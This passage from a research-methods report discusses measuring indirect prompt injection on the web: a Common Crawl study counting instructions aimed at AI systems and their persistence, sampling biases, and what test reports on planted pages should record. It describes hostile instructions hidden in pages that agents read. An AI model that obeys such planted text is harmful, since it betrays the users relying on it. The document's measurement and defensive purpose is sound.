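Researchers also use saved copies to count attacks that others have already published. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 9,676 pages at 285 sites. Many were defensive, such as notices telling AI systems not to reuse a page's content, so the total is not a count of malicious attacks.

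The team then looked for older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already contained an instruction three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% twelve months earlier. Some pages had no copy from twelve months earlier, often because they were new. Counting those as pages without an instruction lowers the twelve-month figure to 59%.

A crawl made at one moment is more likely to catch pages that stay online longer, so it can't establish that most such instructions last for a year or more. Suppose that people publish ten harmful pages a day that last one day each, and one a day that lasts 100 days. At any moment, 10 short-lived pages and 100 long-lived ones are online. Long-lived pages would therefore make up 91% of the harmful pages in a crawl, but only 9% of those published.

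Many infections in the 2014 study of hacked sites lasted five days or less. A crawler that visited each site once in a 30-day period, at a random time, would catch every infection that lasted the whole period but would catch a five-day infection about one time in six. Archived crawls are therefore least informative about brief attacks, including those that exploit breaking news.

In January 2026 the team revisited the pages that had instructions in their HTML. About 34% of those instructions had gone, from sources such as expired listings and edited forms. That seems to conflict with the finding that 93% of instructions were already present three months before the crawl. If instructions came and went at steady rates, about 7% would disappear in the three months after the crawl, similar to the share that had appeared in the three months before it. The difference probably comes from the samples,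 because the January check left out instructions in the headers that a server sends with each page, which may last longer than those in job adverts.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower limit. The crawl rarely covers pages behind a login, the search relied on a list of known English phrases, and a site can show its instructions only to particular AI agents. But one site can repeat the same instruction on thousands of pages, so a count of pages overstates how many people are planting instructions. These counts don't measure how often agents read the instructions.

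### What a test report needs to state

Other researchers can check a test of this kind only if its report separates the three chances and dates each observation. Some studies already record much of what is needed. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images, keeps its fixed questions separate from the changing search results. For each search, it records the provider, time, queries, ranked results and how any caching worked, but a test of planted pages needs to record more.

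| What to state | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| When each page went up, changed and came down | How long an agent could have encountered it |
| When each page was first known to be indexed, and the evidence | Whether a failure came from the index or the model |
| The time of every question | Whether two models faced the same web |
| The model version, settings and search provider | Whether a later result comes from a different system |
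| Saved copies of the ranked results and the text passed to the model | Whether exposure happened, and what competed with the page |
| The number of repeats, and of separate pages and topics | How much of a difference could be chance |
| Results from controls | Whether the answer could have come from elsewhere |
| What the team removed, when, and what it found afterwards | How long the material lingered |

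Tests need to count repeats and topics separately because answers about the same page tend to be similar. Zhou and colleagues had 1,200 cases but treated them as 300 questions with four related results each. For the word-matching search, exposure fell by 78 percentage points, with a cautious 95% interval of 63 to 94 points. The interval is wide, but it doesn't require the four results for each question to be independent.

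The most useful controls take little effort. Asking every question before the page is published shows whether a model can produce the claim without it. Runs in which the page never reaches the model serve the same purpose, as in the Cornell study of user-generated content. Tests of deletion also need a control, such as leaving half of the pages online.

Replaying an experiment exactly takes other records as well as a fixed corpus. Zhou and colleagues list what a replay of theirs would need, including the trained filter, the raw scores and the rankings before and after filtering. They acknowledge that the original records and the trained filter are not available, so nobody can replay the experiment exactly, even though the abstracts are public. Guerra and colleagues released their code and their collection of test topics, which others can reuse, but not the index as it stood on day 25.

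Publishing everything immediately can also spoil a repeat of the test, because news of the first run can enter the answers. A team could keep some unused topics private for a later run and publish hashes of them now, so readers could later confirm that nobody had changed the topics.

A test report should also cover clean-up. It should list any copies the team could not delete and give the date of the last check.
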